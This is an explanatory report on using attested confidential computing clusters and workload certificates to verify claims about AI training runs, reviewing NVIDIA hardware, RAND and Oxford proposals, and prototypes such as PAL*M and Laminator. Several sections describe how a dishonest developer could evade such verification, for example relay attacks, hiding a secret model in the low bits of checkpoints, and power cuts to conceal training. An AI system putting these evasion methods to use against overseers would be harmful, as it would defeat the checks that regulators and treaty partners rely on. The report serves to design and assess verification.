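# Attested confidential training clusters as evidence for claims about AI training runs

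## What is an attested confidential training cluster?

An attested confidential training cluster is a large group of AI chips that trains a model in hardware-protected memory and can produce signed evidence of the software it loaded. The protection keeps the model and its training data away from whoever runs the machines. The evidence lets someone check remotely that the protection is on. Both features come from the cloud business, where they are known as confidential computing. Companies that rent computers want to keep the owner from accessing their data, and they want stronger proof of this than a contract.

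A developer, or the state that hosts it, could also give that evidence to a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner to support a claim about a training run. The Prover makes the claim, the Verifier checks it, and the Operator runs the machines. The Prover and the Operator may be the same party. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that current rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

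### A training run and its checkpoints

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that really came next, work out for every weight which direction would shrink the error, and move all the weights slightly that way. Each chip holds only part of the model or part of the batch, so the chips have to exchange results at every step. (That traffic turns out to be the awkward part of making a whole cluster confidential.)

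Chips in a big cluster often fail, so engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals, called a checkpoint, and restart from the last good one when something breaks. Checkpoints are also useful to a Verifier because they persist, while most of what the chips compute during a run is lost within moments.

The usual yardstick for the size of a run is its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. A round-numbered example helps with the sizes. Take a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, training for 90 days:

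$$10^{4} \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 7.776\times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 7.8\times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is an upper limit, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other. A run at 40% of peak would total about $3\times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. At peak, the example cluster would reach that threshold in just under 12 days.

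The example is not large by 2026 standards. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, is working on a Japanese national project with 27,500 of its newest GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), and *Google, NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion* puts Google's limit at 80,000 GPUs on a single site. The example's chips are not especially fast either, since $10^{15}$ operations per second is about the speed of NVIDIA's older H100 at 16-bit precision.

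### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" starts 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts 185f8db3, which has no visible relation to the first. Anyone with a file can compute its hash quickly, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint, so two parties whose 64 digits match can be confident that they hold the same data, even if it runs to a terabyte.

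A hash also lets someone commit to a fact now and disclose it later, if they hash the fact together with a random string. Suppose a developer wants to commit to its learning rate (the size of those small steps) before a run, without revealing it to competitors. The developer draws a long random string *r*, publishes the hash of "0.0003" followed by *r*, and keeps both parts private. If it hashed only "0.0003", anyone could find the number by hashing every plausible learning rate and looking for a match. Later, the developer shows the Verifier the number and *r*, and the Verifier hashes them. If the result matches the published hash, the Verifier can rule out that the developer changed the number after publishing the hash.

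The published string is a cryptographic commitment. A developer can commit to a dataset, a piece of code or a checkpoint in the same way. The commitment shows that the developer settled on its answer in advance, but it is no evidence that the run used the learning rate 0.0003. Connecting a commitment to what the chips did requires a mechanism on the chips' side.

### The protected part of the machine

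On an ordinary rented server, the Operator's software includes a program called the hypervisor, which divides the machine among customers and can read each customer's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the hypervisor from reading the data in that memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and holds the key in registers that no software can reach. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data.

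Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had tight memory limits. Gloria Z's primer *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) describes the later move to confidential virtual machines, which protect a complete operating system and all its applications. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Confidential virtual machines made TEEs practical for AI because developers no longer had to rewrite their software.

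A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so it needs its own TEE and a safe channel to the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a design in which the driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key at startup and encrypt all data that passes between them. The GPU also disables its debugging ports. According to the white paper, the design does not defend against "sophisticated physical attacks", which is an important limitation when the Prover owns the building and so has physical access to the GPUs.

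Hiding things is half of what a TEE does. The other half is keeping a record of what it loaded. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware folds the result into a register that software can add to but not rewrite:

$$M_{k+1} = H(M_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

Here $c_k$ is the component about to load, $H$ is the hash function, and the bars mean joining two strings end to end. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. Changing one byte of the boot code produces a completely different measurement.

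A measurement is weak evidence if anyone could have made it up, so the chip contains a root of trust, which is a key and some circuitry that the maker certifies. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the company fuses into each GPU at manufacture and that is never exposed to any software, firmware or host system. Everything a Verifier concludes depends on such keys, and therefore on the companies that make and certify them.

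### One report from start to finish

Suppose a Verifier wants to know whether one server in the example cluster has loaded the training software the two sides agreed on. The exchange, called attestation, goes roughly like this.

1. The Verifier generates a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine passes the nonce to the security hardware in the CPU and in each GPU.
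3. Each chip puts together a report containing the nonce, its measurements, its firmware version and its settings, including whether confidential mode is on.
4. Each chip signs its report with an attestation key. The reports go back to the Verifier along with a chain of certificates, each vouching for the one below it, that ends at a root certificate belonging to the chip's maker.
5. The Verifier checks the nonce, the signatures, the certificates and the measurements.

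Each check in the last step rules out a different kind of cheating. A matching nonce shows that the reply is not a replay of one recorded earlier, when the server was running as it should. A valid signature shows that nobody changed the report in transit. The certificates tie the signature to a real chip rather than a program imitating one, and the Verifier must also check that the chip's maker has not revoked them. Anyone can fetch NVIDIA's certificates from its public web service.

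The Verifier needs reference values to interpret the measurements. For firmware, it can compare them with a manifest of known-good values, and NVIDIA offers a remote service that does this for customers, using the GPU's report together with the CPU's. The GPU's measurements cover only its firmware and configuration, so evidence about the training program has to come from the CPU side. There is no such manifest for the training program, so the Verifier needs to know what hash to expect, and must have seen the program or trust somebody who has.

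In a commercial arrangement that NVIDIA describes, the server receives an encrypted model, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, so a server running the wrong software cannot decrypt the model.

Attestation has at least two limits. NVIDIA calls the handshake "typically a one-time startup event", so a report from day 1 of a 90-day run is evidence only about day 1. A hash also identifies a program without showing whether the program is any good. As Gloria Z points out, code that sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality without anyone breaking the encryption, and attestation would still correctly confirm that this code was running.

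### Why developers want this anyway

Developers buy this equipment to protect their model weights, not to satisfy treaty inspectors. The weights of a frontier model are very expensive to produce but fit on a handful of disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. Yet a computer has to hold the weights in usable form to run the model, and that computer often belongs to someone else.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes the resulting conflict. The model's owner does not want to trust the cloud provider or the users with the weights, the users do not want to trust anyone with their data, and the provider wants to host the service while assuring both that it cannot see the weights or the data. TEEs offer a way to satisfy all three. The paper also draws on a study by the research organisation RAND that grades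 the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. For the top two grades, which are meant to protect against state-sponsored theft, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with the weights encrypted under a key that the TEE itself generates and with audited, signed code running inside the TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want its weights sealed from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner cannot read them directly. The rest of their paper is about inference (running a finished model), as is most of what vendors publish. But a developer who sealed its weights this way would need a confidential training cluster, and by buying one for security it would also get most of a system for verifying claims about its training runs.

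The slowdown seems tolerable. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance. In its own measurements of a large Qwen model running on a Blackwell server, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Those figures are for inference, and training might slow down more because it moves far more data between chips.

### From one GPU to a rack

The H100, part of the Hopper generation, was the first NVIDIA GPU to support confidential computing, and its first confidential mode protected one GPU at a time. Some of the governance literature still describes the technology that way. Ansari, for example, wrote in April 2026 that current implementations do not support workloads on several GPUs, citing an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues.

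This was out of date when it appeared. Eight months before, Nertney and Mandakolathur had described a Hopper mode that puts eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them into a single confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA had announced its general availability, with attestation for the switches as well as the GPUs. In the Hopper version, data moves between the GPUs unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, a security compromise NVIDIA made for performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200 and B200 for multi-GPU use, provided that every GPU in the server is assigned to the same virtual machine.

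NVIDIA extended confidential computing to a whole rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it announced in January 2026. The rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA describes them and their interconnects as one security domain. VentureBeat called it the first platform to offer confidential computing at rack scale, with encryption on every bus. Part of the change is in the CPU. Hopper and Blackwell servers depend on Intel or AMD processors for the CPU side of the protection, whereas the Vera CPU has its own confidential computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA says the racks are ramping into full production and shipping to customers.

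According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), NVIDIA also extended confidential computing in October 2026 to its previous-generation 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers. At the same time, it launched Confidential Bare Metal for frontier developers who rent whole machines and want to manage all the software on them. Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave are among the cloud companies supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

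Confidential Bare Metal is the version that NVIDIA aims at AI labs. In NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits a lab that wants to protect its weights from the infrastructure owner. It is less suited to verification, because the tenant is the party a Verifier is trying to check.

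Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works. Gu (2026), of IBM Research, says the lack of public specifications makes it harder to assess the security of NVIDIA's GPUs, since the company publishes mostly high-level overviews. The evidence for the Vera Rubin rack is still largely NVIDIA's own description.

### From a rack to a cluster

The example cluster would need 139 racks of 72 GPUs each. Data travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet instead of NVLink, and the security domain that NVIDIA describes covers only a single rack, so training traffic between racks needs some other protection. On earlier GPU generations, turning on confidential mode meant giving up GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly and which large training clusters rely on heavily.

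Attesting many racks as one system is a separate problem from encrypting the cables. If a Verifier checked each of the 139 racks separately and all of them passed, that would show that 139 properly configured racks exist, but not that they were working together on the same run, or even that the machines that answered were the ones doing the training. An unprotected machine could forward the Verifier's nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere and return the chip's reply as its own (a relay attack), or someone could swap a component after the check.

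NVIDIA's engineers are aware of this. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. Among the challenges they have met, they list binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution. The abstract does not explain how the solution works. A node usually means one server, and a rack contains many, so the phrase may refer to joining the servers inside a Vera Rubin rack rather than joining racks together.

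As of December 2026, eight-GPU confidential computing is an established product and rack-scale confidential computing is on the market. NVIDIA has published no protocol for attesting a cluster of thousands of chips as a single system. Ansari was wrong about several GPUs, but is still right that frontier training runs are bigger than anything the technology has been shown to cover.

### What a Prover would want to show

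If all 10,000 chips could attest together, there are three claims a Prover might want to make about a training run.

One claim a developer might make is that a run used no more than a stated number of FLOP, which matters because of thresholds such as the EU's. If a 90-day run on the example cluster stayed below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the cluster averaged under 13% of its peak. That could be true, but the attestation report described above doesn't count operations, so the number has to come from somewhere else.

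Another claim is that a particular program ran on particular data, starting from particular weights. Attestation is most useful for this kind of claim because a measurement is a fingerprint of software. Ansari gives examples of what a regulator might want to learn this way without seeing the weights or the data, such as whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation or kept a prohibited dataset out of training. The remaining difficulty is linking what a server loaded at startup to what it did over the next three months.

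The last claim is that nothing else contributed to the model. For example, it was not partly trained in another data centre, and it did not start from an undeclared checkpoint. This property is called completeness. The other two claims are much less useful without it, because an accurate count of the FLOP in one building doesn't limit how many were used in another. Attestation also supports this claim the least, because a chip only produces a signed report when someone requests one. A Prover could send flawless reports for 139 attested racks and never mention a 140th.

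## How would a training run produce a certificate that outsiders can check?

An attestation report from the first morning of a 90-day run identifies the software that each server loaded that morning. To support a claim about the finished model, the Prover needs a record that also covers the other 89 days and links the program, the data and the starting weights to the final weights. This record is called a workload certificate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed plan for producing one. Nobody has built the full system, but several groups have built small versions of some parts.

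### System software that stays in place

The plan relies on secure boot, which allows a chip to start only if its firmware and operating system have an approved signature. The chip's maker normally decides what to approve, but it may be possible to let the Verifier decide instead. The approved software runs underneath the Prover's training program, where it can monitor the code, the memory and the data moving between chips. Ordinary confidential computing doesn't include this monitoring, because the customer chooses the software inside the protected area.

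An observer is of little use if the Prover can remove it after inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to keep it in place. A firmware update could remove the option to turn off secure boot, though vendors who tried this left vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. A counter in the chip could advance with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware, so a reading of zero at the end of the run would mean that the chip had used approved firmware throughout. The Verifier could also send queries at random moments and require very fast replies, but that may be impossible at a site that stays off outside networks for security. Electricity meters would give a cruder check that the machines never shut down.

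With the software in place, a run would go roughly like this.

1. The Prover loads its job together with a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration covers whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and any data from users. The code needs no separate declaration, since the Prover has to load it anyway.
2. The system software tests the declaration against the code and against the data it sees while the job runs. Alternatively, it keeps a log that makes a later test possible.
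3. If the rules require it, the software also tests the model, data or code for particular properties, such as a pass on a safety evaluation.
4. The cluster signs a certificate containing the results, or containing evidence for the log.
5. The Verifier checks the signature and tests whatever the software left untested.

The tests in steps 2 and 3 can run in different places. The system software can run them on the cluster. The Verifier can run them inside a TEE, which hides the details of the test from the Prover, and the two sides can limit the output to a few bits so that the Verifier can't extract the model. The Verifier can also test the logged data afterwards, in a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Waiting lets the Verifier use a test it hadn't thought of when the run began.

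All of this assumes that every machine in the cluster runs the approved software. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the Prover includes some machines without it. These machines could exchange data without logging it, or a noncompliant CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. One defence is for each chip to require a certificate, signed by the Verifier, from every chip it works with. Another is for a master CPU to keep a list of the cluster's members and include it in the workload certificate, where an unexpected addition or omission would be visible.

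Cloud software already does some of this. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing jobs across many machines. Each machine sends a report containing the GPU's evidence and the CPU's measurement, and a central service verifies the two together to control which machines join. A Verifier would also want evidence that the machines stayed connected for the whole run, and Baker and colleagues propose encrypted links or occasional repeat challenges to provide it.

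### Hidden data and hidden models

Baker and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot reliably identify the training data and the model just by watching what enters and leaves the cluster. The Prover can encode the real training data in files that look harmless and have the program decode them inside. The program can also generate synthetic data within the cluster, so that data never enters from outside. Model weights can also leave the cluster disguised as other output.

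Checkpoints have enough room to hide an entire second model. Suppose the declared model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, so that one copy takes up 2 terabytes, and the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour. Over 90 days that makes 2,160 checkpoints. Suppose also that the declared model is a decoy, and the Prover is secretly training another model of the same size on part of the cluster. The Prover replaces the least significant bit of each weight in the decoy's checkpoints with one bit of the secret model, which changes the decoy very little. Sixteen checkpoints are enough to carry the whole secret model out. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn about the same trick in *Verification for International AI Governance*, with data hidden in the last bits of timestamps or floating-point numbers. The certificate's hashes of the decoy checkpoints would all be correct, and its only error would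 be the label "trained model".

So the system software has to work out from the inside what each piece of data is for. In training, the chips repeatedly pool their results in an operation called all-reduce, and Baker and colleagues point out that the weights are involved in this operation and are also the cluster's main output. Software could look for the block of memory that behaves this way and check whether it is the one the Prover declared. But the Prover writes the training program and can make it confusing on purpose. Baker and colleagues list verifying the code and the locations of models and data "despite any potential obfuscation" as an open research problem. Until somebody solves it, the second step of their plan is more of a research goal than a procedure. The certificate would be good at catching mistakes and lazy cheating, but much less effective against a Prover with time and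 skilled engineers.

### Commit first, open later

Harack and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, start from an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing. Under this ideal, nobody else can tell what the Prover computed, but the Prover can prove exactly and completely what it computed, when and where it chooses. They know of no system that achieves this and propose two ways to approximate it. One would add new recording hardware to the network, and the other uses the TEEs already in leading AI chips.

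In the TEE version, the Prover trains its model in its own data centre, after both sides have inspected the hardware and set up continuous monitoring against tampering. The TEEs attest to the system and its code, and they issue cryptographic commitments to the input data, the output data and any code that the Prover wants to keep secret. Both sides keep the commitments. Later the Prover encrypts the real data and sends it to a neutral data centre that the two sides run jointly. A TEE there hashes the data and compares the result with the commitments. If they match, the Verifier's tests run on the data. Only the test results leave the neutral site, which deletes everything else.

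A rule might ban training on certain virology papers. The Verifier may not want to reveal which papers, and the Prover doesn't want to reveal its dataset. In the neutral data centre, a program can search the dataset for the papers and report yes or no. If the Prover removed the papers from the copy it sent, the altered copy's hash would not match the commitment from the time of the run.

This demands less of the software during training than the live checks do, because the software has to commit to everything but doesn't have to interpret any of it. However, the Prover has to store the data behind each commitment, since the commitment is useless once that data is deleted. In the example above, the commitments to all 2,160 checkpoints take up 69 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, but the checkpoints themselves take up about 4.3 petabytes, so the two sides would probably settle for fewer checkpoints.

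Hidden data and hidden models are still a problem, but the Verifier can deal with them better because it can examine the code and the data together without slowing the run down. Any routine that unpacks hidden data has to be somewhere in the code, however well the Prover has disguised it.

Harack and colleagues say their scheme can check only rules that a computer can test on digital files. Computations that use outside tools such as the internet are a bigger difficulty, because data can then flow in and out in ways that the commitments don't account for. They think this problem may be impossible to solve. It could rule out the scheme for much of today's training, in which models practise using tools. They also warn that a capable state might find flaws in confidential computing itself and use them to steal the data or falsify the results.

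### A sample certificate

Definitions from two related papers, which share several authors, help to fill in what a certificate would contain. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, define a "proof of training" as a signature made inside a TEE that binds four hashes together:

$$\text{Sign}\big(h(M),\ h(A),\ h(D),\ h(T)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the trained model, $A$ its architecture, $D$ the training data and $T$ the training settings. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers, and the GPU's attestation.

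Software computes these four hashes, not the chip. The software then hashes the whole certificate and puts the result in a small space in the chip's attestation report that can hold any data, and the chip signs the report. The signature covers every field, but its meaning differs between fields. The chip measured its firmware itself, but for the training data it confirms only that software with a certain measurement supplied a certain value. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, suggests thinking of Intel's version as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash".

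No cluster of this size has issued a workload certificate. If the example cluster issued one a day, the last one might look like this. The declaration and the list of members come from the plan by Baker and colleagues.

| Field | Entry for day 90 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The Verifier's random number for that day | Hardware |
| Chips | Identities of 10,000 GPUs and their host CPUs | Hardware for each identity; system software for the claim that they worked as one cluster |
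| Chip state | Firmware versions; confidential mode on | Hardware |
| System software | Hash of the approved version | Hardware |
| Training program | Hash of the code and its libraries | Hardware if the program is part of the image measured at launch; otherwise system software |
| Declaration | Training job; locations of weights and data | The Prover, except where system software can check it |
| Settings | Commitment to the architecture, learning rate and so on | System software for the hash; the Prover for the label |
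| Starting weights | Commitment to the last checkpoint of day 89 | The same |
| Training data | Commitment to the records read on day 90 | The same |
| Checkpoints | 24 hourly commitments, the last being the finished model | The same |
| Chip time | 240,000 GPU-hours | System software |
| Serial number | 90, with the hash of certificate 89, so that a missing certificate leaves a gap | System software |
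| Signatures | One from each host CPU, with certificates leading to the maker's root | Hardware |

A Verifier would check the certificates as a chain. The starting weights of day 90 have to match the last checkpoint of day 89, and so on back to day 1, where the starting weights should be random or those of a model the Prover has declared. The chain can continue after training. If a later certificate records a safety evaluation of a model with the same hash as the last checkpoint, the Verifier knows that the evaluation tested this model and not a safer one.

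The rows that rest on hardware cover equipment and software versions. Nearly everything a regulator would ask about the model is in the other rows, which depend on software the Verifier has approved and on labels the Prover supplied. The permanent system software doesn't exist yet, and without it the Prover's own training program would have to fill in those rows. A Verifier who has read that program and knows its hash can still trust the rows to some extent. If the program is secret, the hardware's signature on the training-data row is about as strong as evidence as an unsupported statement from the Prover.

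### What people have built

The working systems fall well short of what this table describes, and two of the best known don't concern training. In one of these, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined piloted confidential computing for AI safety evaluations. Harack and colleagues cite OpenMined's December 2024 account of the pilot as a practical example of cooperative verification. The pilot is evidence that a developer and a government body can organise such an exchange, but it corresponds to the testing that comes after a training run.

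The other is a prototype that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) present in *Attestable Audits*. A model's owner sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result that contains hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. People who use the model later can check that it is the one that passed.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, so the team used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one, a multiple-choice exam, it got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 versus $0.12 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the paper's price table. The paper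 also reports a cost ratio of 21.7, but that compares an ordinary, unprotected CPU with a GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also say confidential computing didn't yet work across several GPUs, but that limit no longer applies to servers like the one in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

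Of the systems that cover training, AICert has the most product-like design. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security. Publishing code and data doesn't prove that they produced a model, because a second run with the same code and data can yield different weights. AICert therefore records the link between the code, data and weights during training. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component on most server motherboards, stores hashes of the software as the machine boots. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights.

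AICert's main attraction is that it works with ordinary GPUs. But it handles only fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with public data, and no outside party has audited it. Aguirre and Millet also overstate what it can do when they write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. A hash only identifies a dataset, so someone still has to check it for poisoned data, and they later concede that the project has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets.

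Duddu and colleagues' system, Laminator, trains models inside an Intel SGX enclave, without a GPU. Its six test models have between about 12,000 and 14.7 million parameters (weights). Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and almost too little to measure for the larger jobs, because one signature takes about 30 milliseconds however long the job is. Most of the time went to the training itself, which took 59 hours for a model with 2 million parameters that learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

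The obvious remedy is to give the heavy arithmetic to a GPU, in one of two ways. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses the older GPUs that many people have, and treats them as untrusted because they offer no protection. A TEE on the CPU keeps the model, the random numbers and the optimiser (the part that updates the weights). The GPU calculates which way each weight should move, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of those results to catch cheating before it updates the model. The paper aims to certify training that protects the privacy of people in the dataset, but the same division of work might suit other claims.

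PAL\*M instead uses a GPU with its own TEE, and it comes closest so far to producing a certificate for training a language model. Chantasantitam and colleagues built it on an Intel server with a single H100. A secure channel ties the protected virtual machine to that particular GPU, and the signed evidence includes the GPU's report.

The most useful idea in PAL\*M is its way of committing to the data. Language-model datasets are usually too large for memory, so they stay on a disk, which the Operator controls, and the program fetches records in random order. If the software hashed the dataset at the start, the Operator could change a record between the hash and its use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of reading, so the system uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the records together:

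$$\text{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is record number $i$, and $q$ is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the result identifies the dataset however the program shuffled it. Each record goes in with its number attached, so the Operator can't answer a request for record 7 with record 12.

To test this, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a collection of books, which took about 400 minutes. The certificate added about three seconds (0.014%) when the dataset was in protected memory and 24 minutes (5.6% of the total) when it was on disk. They also certified fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the extra time never exceeded 2.3%. The relative overhead falls as models grow, because hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds for any model, while the training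 computation per record rose from 43 milliseconds for GPT-2 to 311 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For a frontier model, the time added by hashing the data should be negligible.

They also used a formal verification tool to prove that someone in control of the host machine could not forge or replay a certificate. The proof assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described, and it does not cover physical attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU.

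The GPT-2 run used under 7 GPU-hours, while a frontier run on the example cluster would use 21.6 million, about three million times as many. Its certificate would also have to show that thousands of machines were working on the same model, which a certificate for one GPU doesn't have to do. The multiset hash would help with part of this. If each machine hashes its own share of the data, multiplying the results gives the hash of the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including the question of what happens when some of the machines are corrupt.

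## Why does attestation prove less when the prover owns the hardware?

The security proof for the GPT-2 certificate excludes physical attacks, as do many guarantees in confidential computing. A cloud customer can usually accept this exclusion, because the people who could open the server are the cloud company's technicians, who have little to gain from attacking a customer and would have to get past their employer's guards. The risk is greater for a Verifier checking a developer's own cluster, because the technicians and the guards both work for the party making the claim.

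### Who relies on the report

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a cloud setting in which the model owner, the server operator and the data owner all distrust each other. A TEE helps because anyone with a secret can check the machine before sending it the secret.

When a developer uses its own cluster to support a claim about a training run, the same parties have different interests.

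| | Ordinary confidential computing | Checking a developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code? | The customer, or a supplier whose code the customer can check | The Prover, apart from any system software the Verifier has approved |
| Who owns and runs the machines? | A cloud company | The Prover |
| Whose secrets are inside? | The customer's | The Prover's |
| Who relies on the report? | The customer | The Verifier |
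| Who gains if the report is false? | The Operator, or someone who has bribed or hacked it | The Prover |

In the cloud, a false attestation report can be used to steal a customer's code or data. In verification, the Prover supplies the report and benefits if it is false. The Verifier has no code or data of its own in the cluster, so it has nothing to withhold if a machine looks suspicious.

The adversary may also be much more capable. Gloria Z describes the usual opponent in confidential computing as a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners commercially. Under a treaty, the adversary could be a state that wants to train models secretly, has had access to the data centre in advance and has influence over the hardware vendors.

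### All the machines, for all 90 days

A customer with a secret decides which machines receive it and can ignore whatever else a machine does after it fails attestation and is refused the key. But the Verifier has to consider what every machine does, including machines that never sent a report.

Suppose the example cluster consists of 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised. A customer who puts a model on one server has a 99.9% chance that the server is sound. The chance that all 1,250 are sound is much lower:

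$$0.999^{1250} \approx 0.29$$

A customer who trains on the whole cluster faces the same odds, but can drop any server it doubts. The Verifier can't, because a suspect server might be the one doing the forbidden work. The calculation also assumes that servers are compromised at random, whereas a dishonest Prover would choose which ones to compromise.

Even when a server is sound, its attestation may not cover everything that runs on it. Gloria Z points out that a hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine next to the one the auditor checked, running a different model without monitoring. Cloud customers pay for virtual machines to be isolated from each other, but that isolation also prevents any monitor in the first machine from detecting the second.

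Adding independent operators would help the Verifier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, explains that having more operators run the same job strengthens integrity, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result, but weakens secrecy, because any dishonest operator can leak a secret. A developer's own cluster has only one operator, however many machines it contains, so somebody else would have to rerun part of the job for the Verifier to benefit.

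The timing also differs. When a model's provider releases its decryption keys only after attestation, as NVIDIA recommends, it checks the hardware just before taking its main risk and loses nothing if the check fails. The Verifier has no such moment and instead receives 90 daily certificates, each only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it was that day. If the Prover obtained a signing key on day 30, any false certificates it issued from then on would carry valid signatures.

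Fresh daily challenges limit what a Prover can forge with a stolen key. Each certificate contains the Verifier's random number for the day and the hash of the previous certificate, so a Prover who obtains a key on day 30 can't replace the 29 certificates that the Verifier already holds. But the Verifier would need to know that the theft happened on day 30 and not before the run started.

The Verifier does have one advantage over a customer protecting its weights. A regulator who discovers a false certificate a year later can still act on it, while a customer who discovers a leak that late has little recourse because nobody can take back stolen weights.

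The two uses also differ in what happens when a machine stops responding. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protection, which is reasonable for secrecy, since an Operator who cuts the power delays the customer's work without exposing it. But an Operator could also use a power cut to hide a week of forbidden training from a Verifier. The rules therefore need to specify how to treat a missing certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

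### Encryption also shuts out the Verifier

Confidential mode makes it harder for an inspector who distrusts a certificate to measure the machine some other way. GPUs have performance counters, which record how the chip is using its circuits and help engineers find bottlenecks. Someone outside the TEE could use the same counters to infer what the program is doing, so NVIDIA turns them off in confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The chip also gives the management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to look after the server, only anonymous information about the card's health.

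All of this protects a customer from a prying Operator, but it would hinder an inspector just as much. Counters would help an inspector compare a declared workload with what the chip did, but they can also leak secrets. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance that recovers secrets from counters on AMD processors. NVIDIA has a development mode that keeps the encryption on and makes the counters available again, but a Prover who used it for a real run would give up some of the secrecy it bought the equipment for.

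Encrypted connections cause a similar problem. On Blackwell, a device monitoring the traffic between GPUs would record only encrypted data. Unless the Prover shares the keys, the recording would show how much data passed and when, but not which model the data belonged to.

A monitor inside the encrypted area, like the permanent system software in the plan by Baker and colleagues, could have access to everything, but the Verifier would be relying on the TEE to protect that monitor from the Prover, who has the machine. An independent measurement is most useful when the TEE has failed, and a monitor inside the TEE would probably fail along with it.

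### What the two uses share

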